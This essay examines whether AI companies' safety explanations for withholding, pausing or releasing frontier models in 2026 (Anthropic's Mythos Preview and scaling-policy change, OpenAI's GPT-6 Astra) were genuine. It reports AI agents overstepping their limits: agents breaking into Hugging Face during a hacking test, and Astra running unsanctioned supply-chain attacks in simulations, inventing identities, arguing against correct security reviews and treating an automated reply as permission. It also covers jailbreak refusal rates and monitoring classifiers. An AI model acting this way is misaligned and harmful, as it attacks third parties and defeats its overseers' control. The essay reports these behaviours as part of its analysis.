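Withholding a model protects people only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, argued that they largely could. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how the company took one of Anthropic's showcased flaws, from the operating system FreeBSD, and isolated the function (a short, self-contained section of a program) that contained it. AISLE told eight models where the function's input came from and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight explained it fully.

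Fort acknowledged the obvious objection that Mythos Preview had to find the function first. He wrote that his experiments showed only that much of the reasoning was widely available once somebody had isolated the code, not that small models could discover the flaw and build an attack by themselves.

A reader then noticed that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the repaired version of the function. AISLE tested six models on the repaired code, three times each, and published the results on April 9. The models raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs. This makes the original result much less impressive, because a model that reports flaws in nearly all code will almost always flag code that is actually flawed. Fort took the false alarms as evidence that a good system needs other parts to filter out errors.

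Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection directly. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, tested five models on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, giving them either the whole file or only the relevant function. It ran each model eight times on each task. With whole files, the models named the right function as their main finding in 3 of 80 runs, and none gave a complete explanation. They did much better with the function alone. The three leading commercial models identified the FreeBSD flaw in every run, although Google's missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. Semgrep also complained that AISLE's prompts had described how the flaws worked.

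Neither experiment shows how far ahead Mythos Preview was. AISLE gave its models no tools, Semgrep used a simple prompt, and neither ran Mythos Preview alongside the others. Anthropic had let its model form a guess about a program, test it and try again, and older models might also do better under those conditions. Each company also has a commercial interest in its conclusion. AISLE, which has built a system around its models, argues that such a system matters more than the model. Semgrep found, in a result it called "not unwelcome", that models do best when another tool first picks out the suspicious code.

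The UK institute made a fairer comparison by putting several models through the same simulation. Together, the tests suggest that in April Mythos Preview offered attackers a real advantage in searching large programs and carrying out long attacks, but much less of one in recognizing a flaw that someone had already located.

### Similar models on sale

The best comparison for Mythos Preview was Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy. Opus 4.6 could also find previously unknown flaws, and it completed 16 steps of the institute's simulated attack, about half, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. That gap doesn't obviously separate a model that is safe to release to everyone from one that is safe to release to only about fifty organizations. The Firefox test showed a clearer difference, since Opus 4.6 hardly ever produced a working attack. Anthropic therefore had reason to treat the two models differently,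 but it never said where between them the limit for general release lay.

No rival seems to have had a comparable model on general sale on April 7, but that changed within weeks. On April 30 the UK institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same 32-step attack in two of ten runs and had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of shorter tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten, but ten runs each are too few for that difference to be meaningful. OpenAI sold the public a version with strict safeguards and gave vetted defenders a less restricted one.

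GPT-5.5 is a weak comparator because it is a rival's model, and it can't show what Anthropic believed at the start of April. Anthropic estimated then that a comparable model was six to 18 months away, which was badly wrong. The company may have been exaggerating its lead, or it may have misjudged its rivals, as companies sometimes do. But GPT-5.5 did weaken the argument for continuing to withhold Mythos Preview, because attackers would soon have alternatives and defenders had less time than Anthropic had promised them.

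### Milder options

Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview with its most dangerous uses blocked, as it later did with Fable 5. It already had part of what it needed in the classifiers described in the system card. These programs monitored the model's work and sorted suspicious behavior into three groups, ranging from activity that is almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms, to routine searches for flaws. Anthropic did not let the classifiers block anything during Project Glasswing, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do. It planned to block the worst group and much of the middle one in models for the public.

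The question is whether blocking would have worked well enough in April, and only Anthropic knows how often the classifiers missed an attack then. Anthropic said it needed to refine the safeguards on a less dangerous model first, which is a sensible way to test safeguards that may fail.

As with Kodak's unpatented parts, one could object that the refusal was broader than its reason justified, because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from biologists and novelists as well as hackers. Anthropic answers that the hacking skill comes from the model's general ability to write code and reason, so it can't simply remove that skill and sell the rest. By June, however, a much narrower restriction was feasible. Early data showed that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without handing anything to the weaker model.

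Another problem with the capacity explanation is that a company with too few computers can raise its price, limit how much each customer uses or make people wait instead of refusing to sell. Mythos Preview already had a price five times that of Anthropic's standard Opus model in June, and a small public release at that price might have paid well. Skeptics can reply that Anthropic would have had to take computers away from its existing customers. Amodei said that the company had planned for its computing power to grow tenfold in a year, but that revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. A company growing that fast might well prefer not to launch its most expensive model at any price.

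### Timing and cost

In March, before the official announcement, The Decoder predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would time the release of their strongest models to suit share offerings planned for later in the year. Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic's filing. A prediction deserves more weight than a coincidence noticed afterwards, but this one was vague enough to fit almost any release in 2026.

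The April decision involved no such coincidence. It came 12 days after the leak, which may have hurried the announcement. But the leaked document had a publication date and looked like part of a planned launch, so Anthropic was going to announce the model anyway.

Withholding the model is good evidence of sincerity if it was expensive. Amodei said it was, and Anthropic also gave away $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. The free use cost Anthropic less than it seems, since $100 million is about a fifth of 1% of its annual sales, which were running at about $47 billion by early June. The company also benefited from the program, which put its best model in front of large potential customers such as JPMorganChase, whose chief executive appeared on stage with Amodei in May. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic regards the financial sector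 as a key market. The announcement also brought Anthropic publicity by setting off crisis meetings among senior officials.

The larger difficulty is that withholding the model was a real sacrifice only if Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the public, so the sacrifice can't be evidence that it did.

Anthropic's denial is also narrower than it looks. The spokesperson was answering a report about 70 more organizations and went on to talk about "bringing additional parties in". A company could have enough computing power for 120 organizations but far too little for the public. Those who alleged a shortage aren't ideal sources either, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic for investors and White House officials were reported only as believing that capacity was low.

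### Which explanation fits the facts?

The table compares two simple explanations: that Anthropic withheld the model because of hacking, and that it did so because it could not serve the public.

| Fact | Better predicted by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The March draft planned a limited first release because of hacking | Safety | Nobody had yet complained about access |
| The same draft called for more efficiency before general release | Capacity | The danger of hacking doesn't depend on running costs |
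| The UK institute confirmed unusual hacking ability | Safety, slightly | The danger would exist whatever the motive |
| Anthropic offered the public no rationed or expensive version | Safety | Scarcity usually leads to high prices and waiting lists |
| Anthropic tried to admit about 70 more organizations | Both | The number was small enough to vet and to serve |
| OpenAI and some officials believed computers were short | Capacity, slightly | Neither was a neutral, fully informed witness |
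| Opus 4.7 received new safeguards first | Safety | Anthropic had announced this step in April |
| The price for models of this class fell by 60% by June | Capacity, slightly | It suggests, but doesn't prove, lower running costs |
| Fable 5 went on general sale while Mythos 5 stayed restricted | Safety | The two share a model and a price |
| The June release followed the share-offering filing | Both | Investors like sales, whatever had delayed them |

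The evidence favors the safety explanation overall, but some of the supporting evidence overlaps. The safeguards on Opus 4.7 and the restriction on Mythos 5 both show that Anthropic took hacking seriously after April, but they are weaker evidence of the reason for its decision in April. The capacity explanation has one very strong piece of evidence, the company's own draft, and several weak ones.

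Anthropic most plausibly restricted the model for both safety and a shortage of computing power, but publicly gave only the safety reason. The risk of hacking explains the form of the restriction, which limited access to vetted defenders and monitored their use, much better than the shortage does. The shortage may explain why the company found the restriction easy to accept. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the safety reason outright, because it would have had to plan the deception before the leak and then keep up inconvenient safeguards for months.

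### A provisional measure or a convenient one?

If Anthropic's restriction was a provisional measure, nine weeks was a reasonable time to review it. Anthropic had stated its condition for wider release in advance, tried the safeguards on an Opus model as promised, and brought in outside attackers to test Fable 5 before selling it. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

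In May the UK institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). So Anthropic can't have released Fable 5 because it had found models of this class harmless. Either the safeguards had improved or something else had changed.

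Skeptics can point to several other changes. The draft had called for a more efficient model, and by June Anthropic was charging 60% less. It had arranged more computing power, including a deal with xAI worth $1.25 billion a month. It was about to sell shares, and a rival was selling a similar model. The condition about safeguards was so vague that Anthropic could declare it met whenever these other matters were settled. As late as June 4, Digital Applied (2026) reported that Anthropic said it lacked the safeguards for a safe release, and Fable 5 went on sale five days later. That report may only have repeated the April explanation, but it illustrates how little outsiders knew about the company's progress.

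Some of Fable 5's safeguards also protect Anthropic's business. They reroute requests about hacking and biology, as well as attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Dean Ball called the hidden limit on people building advanced AI "shockingly hostile". A company can be honest about its concerns over hacking and still use the same safeguards against competitors.

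Defenders have a good answer on the main point. If capacity had been the only obstacle, Anthropic could have removed the safeguards once it had enough computers, or at least sold Mythos 5 to anyone willing to pay, but it did neither. Penn said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to turn away some legitimate work, which annoys paying customers. In October Anthropic still required security professionals to apply for versions with fewer blocks, although it had widened that program to three levels of access. Running those versions costs no more than running the public one, so a shortage of computers can't explain why Anthropic restricts access to them.

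This makes it likely that the fear of hacking was genuine in June, and so probably in April too. But it doesn't show that the safeguards determined the release date. If the safeguards had been ready in early May and the computers in early June, or the other way round, Fable 5 would have appeared on the same day, with the same safeguards and the same statement from Penn.

### The documents that would decide it

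As in Apple's case, internal records could settle the argument. A few kinds of document would be worth more than any amount of further testing:

- Launch plans from before the hacking tests. If Anthropic had scheduled a general release and canceled it when the results arrived, safety made the difference. If it had never scheduled one because of running costs, safety made much less.
- Forecasts of computing capacity from March and April. These would show how many customers the company thought it could serve, and at what price.
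- The edits between the leaked draft and the April announcement. A comment explaining why someone removed the remark about efficiency could be innocent or very damaging.
- Messages among the people who made the decision. They would show who had read the test results and whether anyone proposed a rationed or partly blocked release.
- The classifiers' results from April to June, together with any target the company had set. If the safeguards reached the target in May and Anthropic waited, it was waiting for something else.

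Even if the forecasts showed a severe shortage, they would be informative when read with the launch plans. A company short of computing power could still have decided on safety grounds before it did the calculation.

In April, Anthropic could have made such a check possible without revealing any secrets. It published hashes of its reports on unfixed flaws so that it could later prove what it had known. It could also have published hashes of its launch plans, capacity forecasts and release criteria, then shown the originals to an outside reviewer once Fable 5 was on sale.

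## Anthropic's 2026 policy change: safety as the reason not to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It gave safety as the reason, arguing that the world could become less safe if only careful developers paused. Six weeks later, it also gave safety as the reason for holding back Claude Mythos Preview. The argument against pausing needs closer checking than the one for withholding a model, because a company that cared nothing for safety would also want to keep training stronger models.

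### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic (2023) introduced the policy to manage catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using a model to make biological weapons. Each level of dangerous ability required a set of safeguards. According to the original text quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic learns to build them before it has the matching safeguards. Anthropic said in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was adopting these rules unilaterally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called them a "public commitment not to train or deploy" such models without adequate safeguards.

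The promise had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as reckless AI development by a rogue state. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the U.S. government to regulate.

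### What the new version says

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now in the second group, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" by itself. It still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which the February text defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one:

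- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Everyone else is careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

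Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is likely in a race. The new version also makes unclear evidence favor continuing rather than stopping. The old policy required adequate safeguards before Anthropic could continue, whereas the promises to delay now depend on clear or strong evidence about competitors. In April the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes as mostly a clarification.

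Anthropic (2026) also explained what it had learned since 2023. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not clearly shown that the risk was high. It said that the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

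These are substantial reasons, but not all of them were new. RAND published its report in 2024, the year before Anthropic renewed its promise. Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost. So it openly acknowledged the competitive pressure, though it presented that pressure mainly as a danger to the world rather than to its sales.

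### Three premises and a missing step

The argument against pausing alone has three premises, and different evidence bears on each.

The safety argument for not pausing assumes that rivals would continue. The best evidence would be what other developers do when one of them slows down. If rivals delayed their own models in response to a pause, that would count against the assumption. Anthropic conceded in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was relying on a forecast.

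Outsiders could test the claim that rivals have weaker safeguards by trying the same attacks on each company's models and comparing how each company monitors its own use of them. Incident reports are less reliable, because a company that looks harder for failures will find more. Anthropic's own record is mixed. For eleven months, its filters against biological weapons did not run on some contractors' conversations, about 133 million exchanges in all (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

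Anthropic's case for not pausing assumes that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. In its February risk report, the company said that a leading developer can make safety methods cheap enough for others to copy, study dangers early and advise governments with more authority. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. But Anthropic concedes in the report that it may be speeding up less careful developers, who can train on its models' answers, learn from its methods and attract investment because of its success. Relevant evidence would include which safety methods rivals adopted because of Anthropic and how much its launches sped up theirs.

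Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that pausing is worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's work adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' work adds four. If Anthropic pauses and the rivals carry on as before, the total falls from five points to four. A pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from rivals above five points, perhaps because they lose a good example or face less pressure to be careful.

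If Anthropic's share were three points, its absence would have to raise the rivals' share from four to more than seven. The argument is therefore most convincing when Anthropic's models are nearly harmless, which is also when a pause is least necessary. The February report rated the current risks as low, so Anthropic could say it was in this position. But it also expected its case for staying at the frontier to become "more load-bearing" as risks rise, and higher risks make that case harder to make.

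### OpenAI's narrower exception

OpenAI had already dealt with careless rivals in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities. It may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also meet these conditions:

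1. It judges that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's exception applies only if a rival has released a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic withdrew its general promise because of what rivals might do. The exception also covers only the area in which that model is dangerous. If a rival released a model that could help make biological weapons, OpenAI could not use that as a reason to relax its safeguards against hacking.

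OpenAI would still make that judgment itself, and the word "meaningfully" gives it a lot of discretion. Anthropic's new policy is stricter about who must approve such a decision. If the company decides that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose the same danger, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic must also publish a comparison with those rivals, explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to get governments to act.

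An exception like OpenAI's would have addressed Anthropic's worry about careless rivals, and Anthropic already had a similar one. But that exception would not have helped if some safeguards were impossible for any company to build alone. The old promise could then have required a long pause even if every rival behaved well. Anthropic could have dropped only the impossible requirements and kept the promise to pause for the rest. It says it considered defining the higher levels so that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

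### August 2026: one company pauses, the other does not

On August 14, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in which it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a stronger internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but was using it heavily for its own work, and was not slowing development broadly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic said its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. The following Tuesday, OpenAI paused some work because of safety concerns about its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra.

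In February, Anthropic argued that its rivals would carry on if it stopped, and in August it argued that its own safeguards were good enough. These claims answer different questions and can both be true, so the change of explanation need not be a sign of pretext. The August claim is easier to check, and if it is right, Anthropic doesn't need the argument about rivals yet.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, checked the August claim and accepted parts of it. He agreed that the models probably could not carry out complex sabotage in secret. But he doubted that Anthropic would notice if one tried, since it had overlooked models' unintended internet access during its own tests until an incident at OpenAI prompted a review. He also thought Anthropic's report relied too heavily on ruling out eight specific ways in which a model might cause a catastrophe. He argued that Anthropic could not be objective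 in concluding that the benefits of continuing outweighed the risks. He still praised the company for publishing embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet.

The episode is awkward for Anthropic's February argument. OpenAI paused while its rival Anthropic continued, which supports the prediction that a lone pause would not stop everyone else. But OpenAI could have used the same reasoning to keep going, by citing Anthropic's progress.

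### Why claims about rivals are hard to check

Anthropic can test its own models and let outsiders examine the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of the February report. METR, an independent evaluation group, saw unpublished evidence from Anthropic, including an internal review and some monitoring results.

To predict how rivals would respond to a pause, Anthropic would need to know their plans, their unreleased models and how their leaders would react, all of which rivals have good reason to keep secret. The prediction can't be tested unless Anthropic pauses. The Pentagon's prediction about sabotage had the same weakness.

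A forecast about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. If every company expects the others to continue, each will continue and can then point to the others as proof that it was right. They could all be sincere, and they might all have stopped if they had trusted one another.

Anthropic has said when it would delay, so some observations could still count against its position. But the company decides when a model is "highly capable", and it has changed the definition twice, in April and July. Since July, steady progress does not count, even if AI tools make it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, which steady progress is not. But in August, five weeks after the change, it reported signs that its models were speeding up research. Anthropic seems to have revised the threshold as its models approached it, so it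 should expect outsiders to ask whether they would have crossed the old one.

### Convenience and timing

The new policy suited Anthropic commercially. The company was growing fast, and by early June it had filed for a share offering. A promise that might have stopped it from training its next model would have worried investors. A company using safety as an excuse would probably have dropped the promise too, so the change alone is weak evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere.

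The date is more suspicious, because the new policy took effect on the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely. This may be innocent, since a company has good reason to update its rules before a new generation of models arrives, but it raises the question of whether the old rules would have required Anthropic to stop. An internal assessment of Mythos Preview under the old policy, if one exists, would be better evidence of motive than anything the company has published.

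Anthropic's refusal that week to drop its two limits on military use counts in its favor. The refusal was unrelated to pausing, but it shows that the same leaders would accept a large risk for a principle.

Someone who sincerely thinks a lone pause is dangerous should want a joint one. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development, as The Irish Times (2026) reported. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the call came days after the reported share filing. The proposal fits the February argument well, but it is weak evidence of sincerity, because calling for a joint pause is easy and a company near the front might benefit from one.

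Anthropic could also pause in smaller ways without giving up its position. By September, OpenAI had a monitoring system that alerted staff to worrying model activity and automatically paused the activity if they could not resolve the alert within 30 minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had built a similar tool. A pause of hours, or even a few weeks, would be unlikely to let careless rivals take over the field, so the February argument is much stronger against an indefinite pause than against a short one with a stated purpose.

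### A changed mind or a pretext?

Critics say Anthropic broke its word. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers took this view, and that some concluded AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. He adds that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, so if Anthropic meant to pause only when its rivals did the same, it could have written that.

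Anthropic's defenders can answer that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the 2024 exception already contained much of the new argument. Anthropic announced the change openly, explained which parts of the old policy had failed, and accepted new duties to report its risks. It would have attracted less criticism if it had left the promise in the policy and interpreted it loosely whenever a model approached a threshold.

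Both sides can be right, because breaking a promise and giving a false reason for it are different wrongs. A company that sincerely changes its mind may still owe something to the people who trusted it. Anthropic would do fairly well under the rule against after-the-fact reasons, because it changed its policy before admitting to any breach and gave its reasons at the same time. It would have looked much worse if it had trained a model in violation of the old rules and then said that pausing was dangerous.

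The February change was more likely a change of mind under commercial pressure than a pretext. The main idea was in the policy by 2024, and Anthropic named competition as a factor. But even sincere people find it easier to believe an argument that lets them keep doing profitable work, and this can lead them to accept a bad one. Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that its own absence would make rivals more dangerous, which it has supported less well than its claim that rivals would continue.

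A harder test will come if Anthropic builds a "highly capable" model before anyone else, because its policy would then require it to delay unless it could show that it had contained the risks. Zvi already thinks Model 2 is probably the best model in the world. Anthropic will want to tell customers and investors that it is far ahead, but it can avoid the delay by concluding that its lead is small. Anyone who doubts its sincerity can compare what it tells them with what it concludes under the policy.

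## GPT-6 Astra: delayed in August 2026, released in September, its successor cancelled

OpenAI was already holding back its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, when it paused some of its work in August 2026 and Anthropic carried on. It released Astra on September 3 and cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, before the end of the month. OpenAI cited safety for all three decisions. In August it said Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, in early September it said Astra's safeguards were good enough, and in late September it said the successor behaved too badly to release. Each reason needs its own test, because a company that is right about a danger may still be wrong about whether it has contained it.

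### A possible Critical rating

On August 7, OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. Critical is the higher of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework, and no earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond High. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

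- It can find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A hardened system is one with strong protections.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when someone gives it only "a high level desired goal".

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did when carrying out tasks by itself. It also promised to let government agencies and safety organizations test the model.

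OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. Earlier that summer, some of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved. On August 18, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The pause covered its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

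The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, while the extra restrictions on Astra were a response to its possible Critical rating. A company whose agents have just hacked another company will want to secure its systems even if it only fears lawsuits, so the pause is weaker evidence of concern for the public than the restrictions that followed the tests.

### Was the August reason genuine?

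OpenAI's uncertainty when it said "cannot rule out" was more than theoretical, because it had test results suggesting a specific ability. Its restriction fits the WTO's rules on provisional measures quite well. OpenAI had yet to determine whether Astra met a definition it had already published, and it kept testing until it had an answer 25 days later. It was vaguer about safeguards, never saying what result would show they were ready.

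The restriction also followed from a written policy, unlike Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's published threshold somewhat limited its discretion, though the company still decided for itself whether Astra had reached it. A company looking for an excuse would probably not choose one that also restricted its own researchers.

Those restrictions were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitored, and wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A shortage of computing power, the main rival explanation for Anthropic's decision about Mythos, therefore fits the Astra delay poorly. A company short of chips might be glad to postpone a launch, but it would be unlikely to volunteer to use a fifth more computing power on its own experiments.

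OpenAI is the only source for these costs. Outsiders can't work out how many weeks of sales it lost without knowing when it originally planned to release Astra.

The announcement brought some favorable publicity. OpenAI gave the story to Axios first, and three days later Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. But OpenAI made the announcement within a day of reaching its conclusion, when further tests might still have shown Astra was only High, which would have made the company look alarmist. A company that wanted only the publicity could have waited for a firm result.

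The reason given for the August delay was probably genuine. The threshold existed before the decision, the tests supported the decision, and the company accepted costs that brought it little commercial benefit. The break-in gave the company another motive to delay, but that was also mostly about safety.

### From possible danger to release in four weeks

By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, and also found two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened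 operating system. It escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it gained complete control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it had restarted its large training run on August 28 and that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days after that post. In the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI wrote that access was starting with a limited set of organizations and would reach paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

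This restriction closely matches the stated danger. Novelists and accountants could use Astra, but people who wanted help with advanced hacking had to qualify for that help. OpenAI also warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which a company interested only in sales would try to avoid.

Unlike the August announcement, the release depended on a claim that the danger was under control. OpenAI therefore had to show that its safeguards would stop malicious users and keep Astra from doing harm on its own initiative. It offered one main figure for each point.

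**Malicious users.** Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers that look for abuse and teams that investigate suspicious accounts, so a request that Astra accepts may still fail.

Attackers can also try again. If ten different prompts each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a good monitoring system would detect someone making ten of them, but a high refusal rate alone still can't establish that the safeguards are sufficient.

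**Unauthorized actions.** OpenAI added tempting targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The safeguards in the simulation observed but did not block, so the tests measured what the models were inclined to do. OpenAI cautioned that the figures did not describe normal use.

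Going from 56% to zero is a large improvement, but OpenAI had built the test around the Hugging Face break-in, after focusing Astra's training on respect for security restrictions. A company usually fixes the failure it already knows about, and it is harder to show that the model won't fail in a different way.

### A different kind of break-in

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra before the release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on September 28, describes how the institute asked Astra to complete a hacking evaluation and watched whether the model attacked anyone outside it. Another AI program simulated the whole scenario, so nothing real was at risk. The institute turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such behavior to see what Astra would attempt without them.

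Astra carried out complete supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). Typically, Astra chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and invented identities to submit the code for review. Sometimes it built trust first with harmless contributions. In some runs, it argued against security reviews that had correctly identified the problem.

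Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The automated reply was to use its best judgment, and Astra sometimes treated this as permission, even after noting that no human had written it.

OpenAI had described Astra as far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorized scope, but the institute found that Sol was more likely to do so. The findings differ partly because OpenAI stressed *explicit* restrictions. When the institute told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was off limits, complete attacks in the ten most provocative scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra's behavior under incomplete instructions matters at least as much as its response to clear rules, because people seldom list everything an agent must not do.

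OpenAI could reasonably argue that its classifiers might have stopped these attacks, and the institute acknowledged that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognized the simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing team, still found the behavior concerning because Astra also attacked targets it had said were real (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

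OpenAI doesn't seem to have hidden the problem, which counts in its favor. The contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, includes sections on the institute's evaluations. A day later, Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* described simulated attacks on open-source projects. OpenAI therefore probably knew of unfavorable outside results when it judged the safeguards sufficient, and it should be able to explain why they did not change its mind.

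### Who decided that the safeguards were sufficient?

OpenAI let outsiders test Astra, but it chose the standard, weighed the results and announced the verdict itself. It also declared Astra's safeguards sufficient under its current Preparedness Framework two weeks after promising to change that framework. On August 18, it had written that recent progress called for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

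That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because OpenAI had already added protections beyond its earlier practice, and rewriting a policy properly may take months. But "sufficiently minimize" sets no measurable threshold. If OpenAI had announced in August that Astra must refuse, say, 90% of jailbreaks and attack no outside targets in an independent test, anyone could have seen whether it passed. Astra would have met the first of these invented criteria but not the second.

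Outsiders also had little time to object to the release of a Critical model. OpenAI was not legally obliged to give notice, and the UK institute had tested Astra in advance, but OpenAI published its judgment about the model's safeguards only two days before the launch. That was even less notice than Britain gave of its poultry rules. OpenAI also left many details for the system card, which came out with the model.

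OpenAI had an obvious commercial motive to hurry. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as striving to regain the initiative and reported its claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra might come to mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the company had changed several published benchmark results since the previous afternoon. Those changes suggest that the launch team was short of time, though they don't show that anyone rushed the safety tests.

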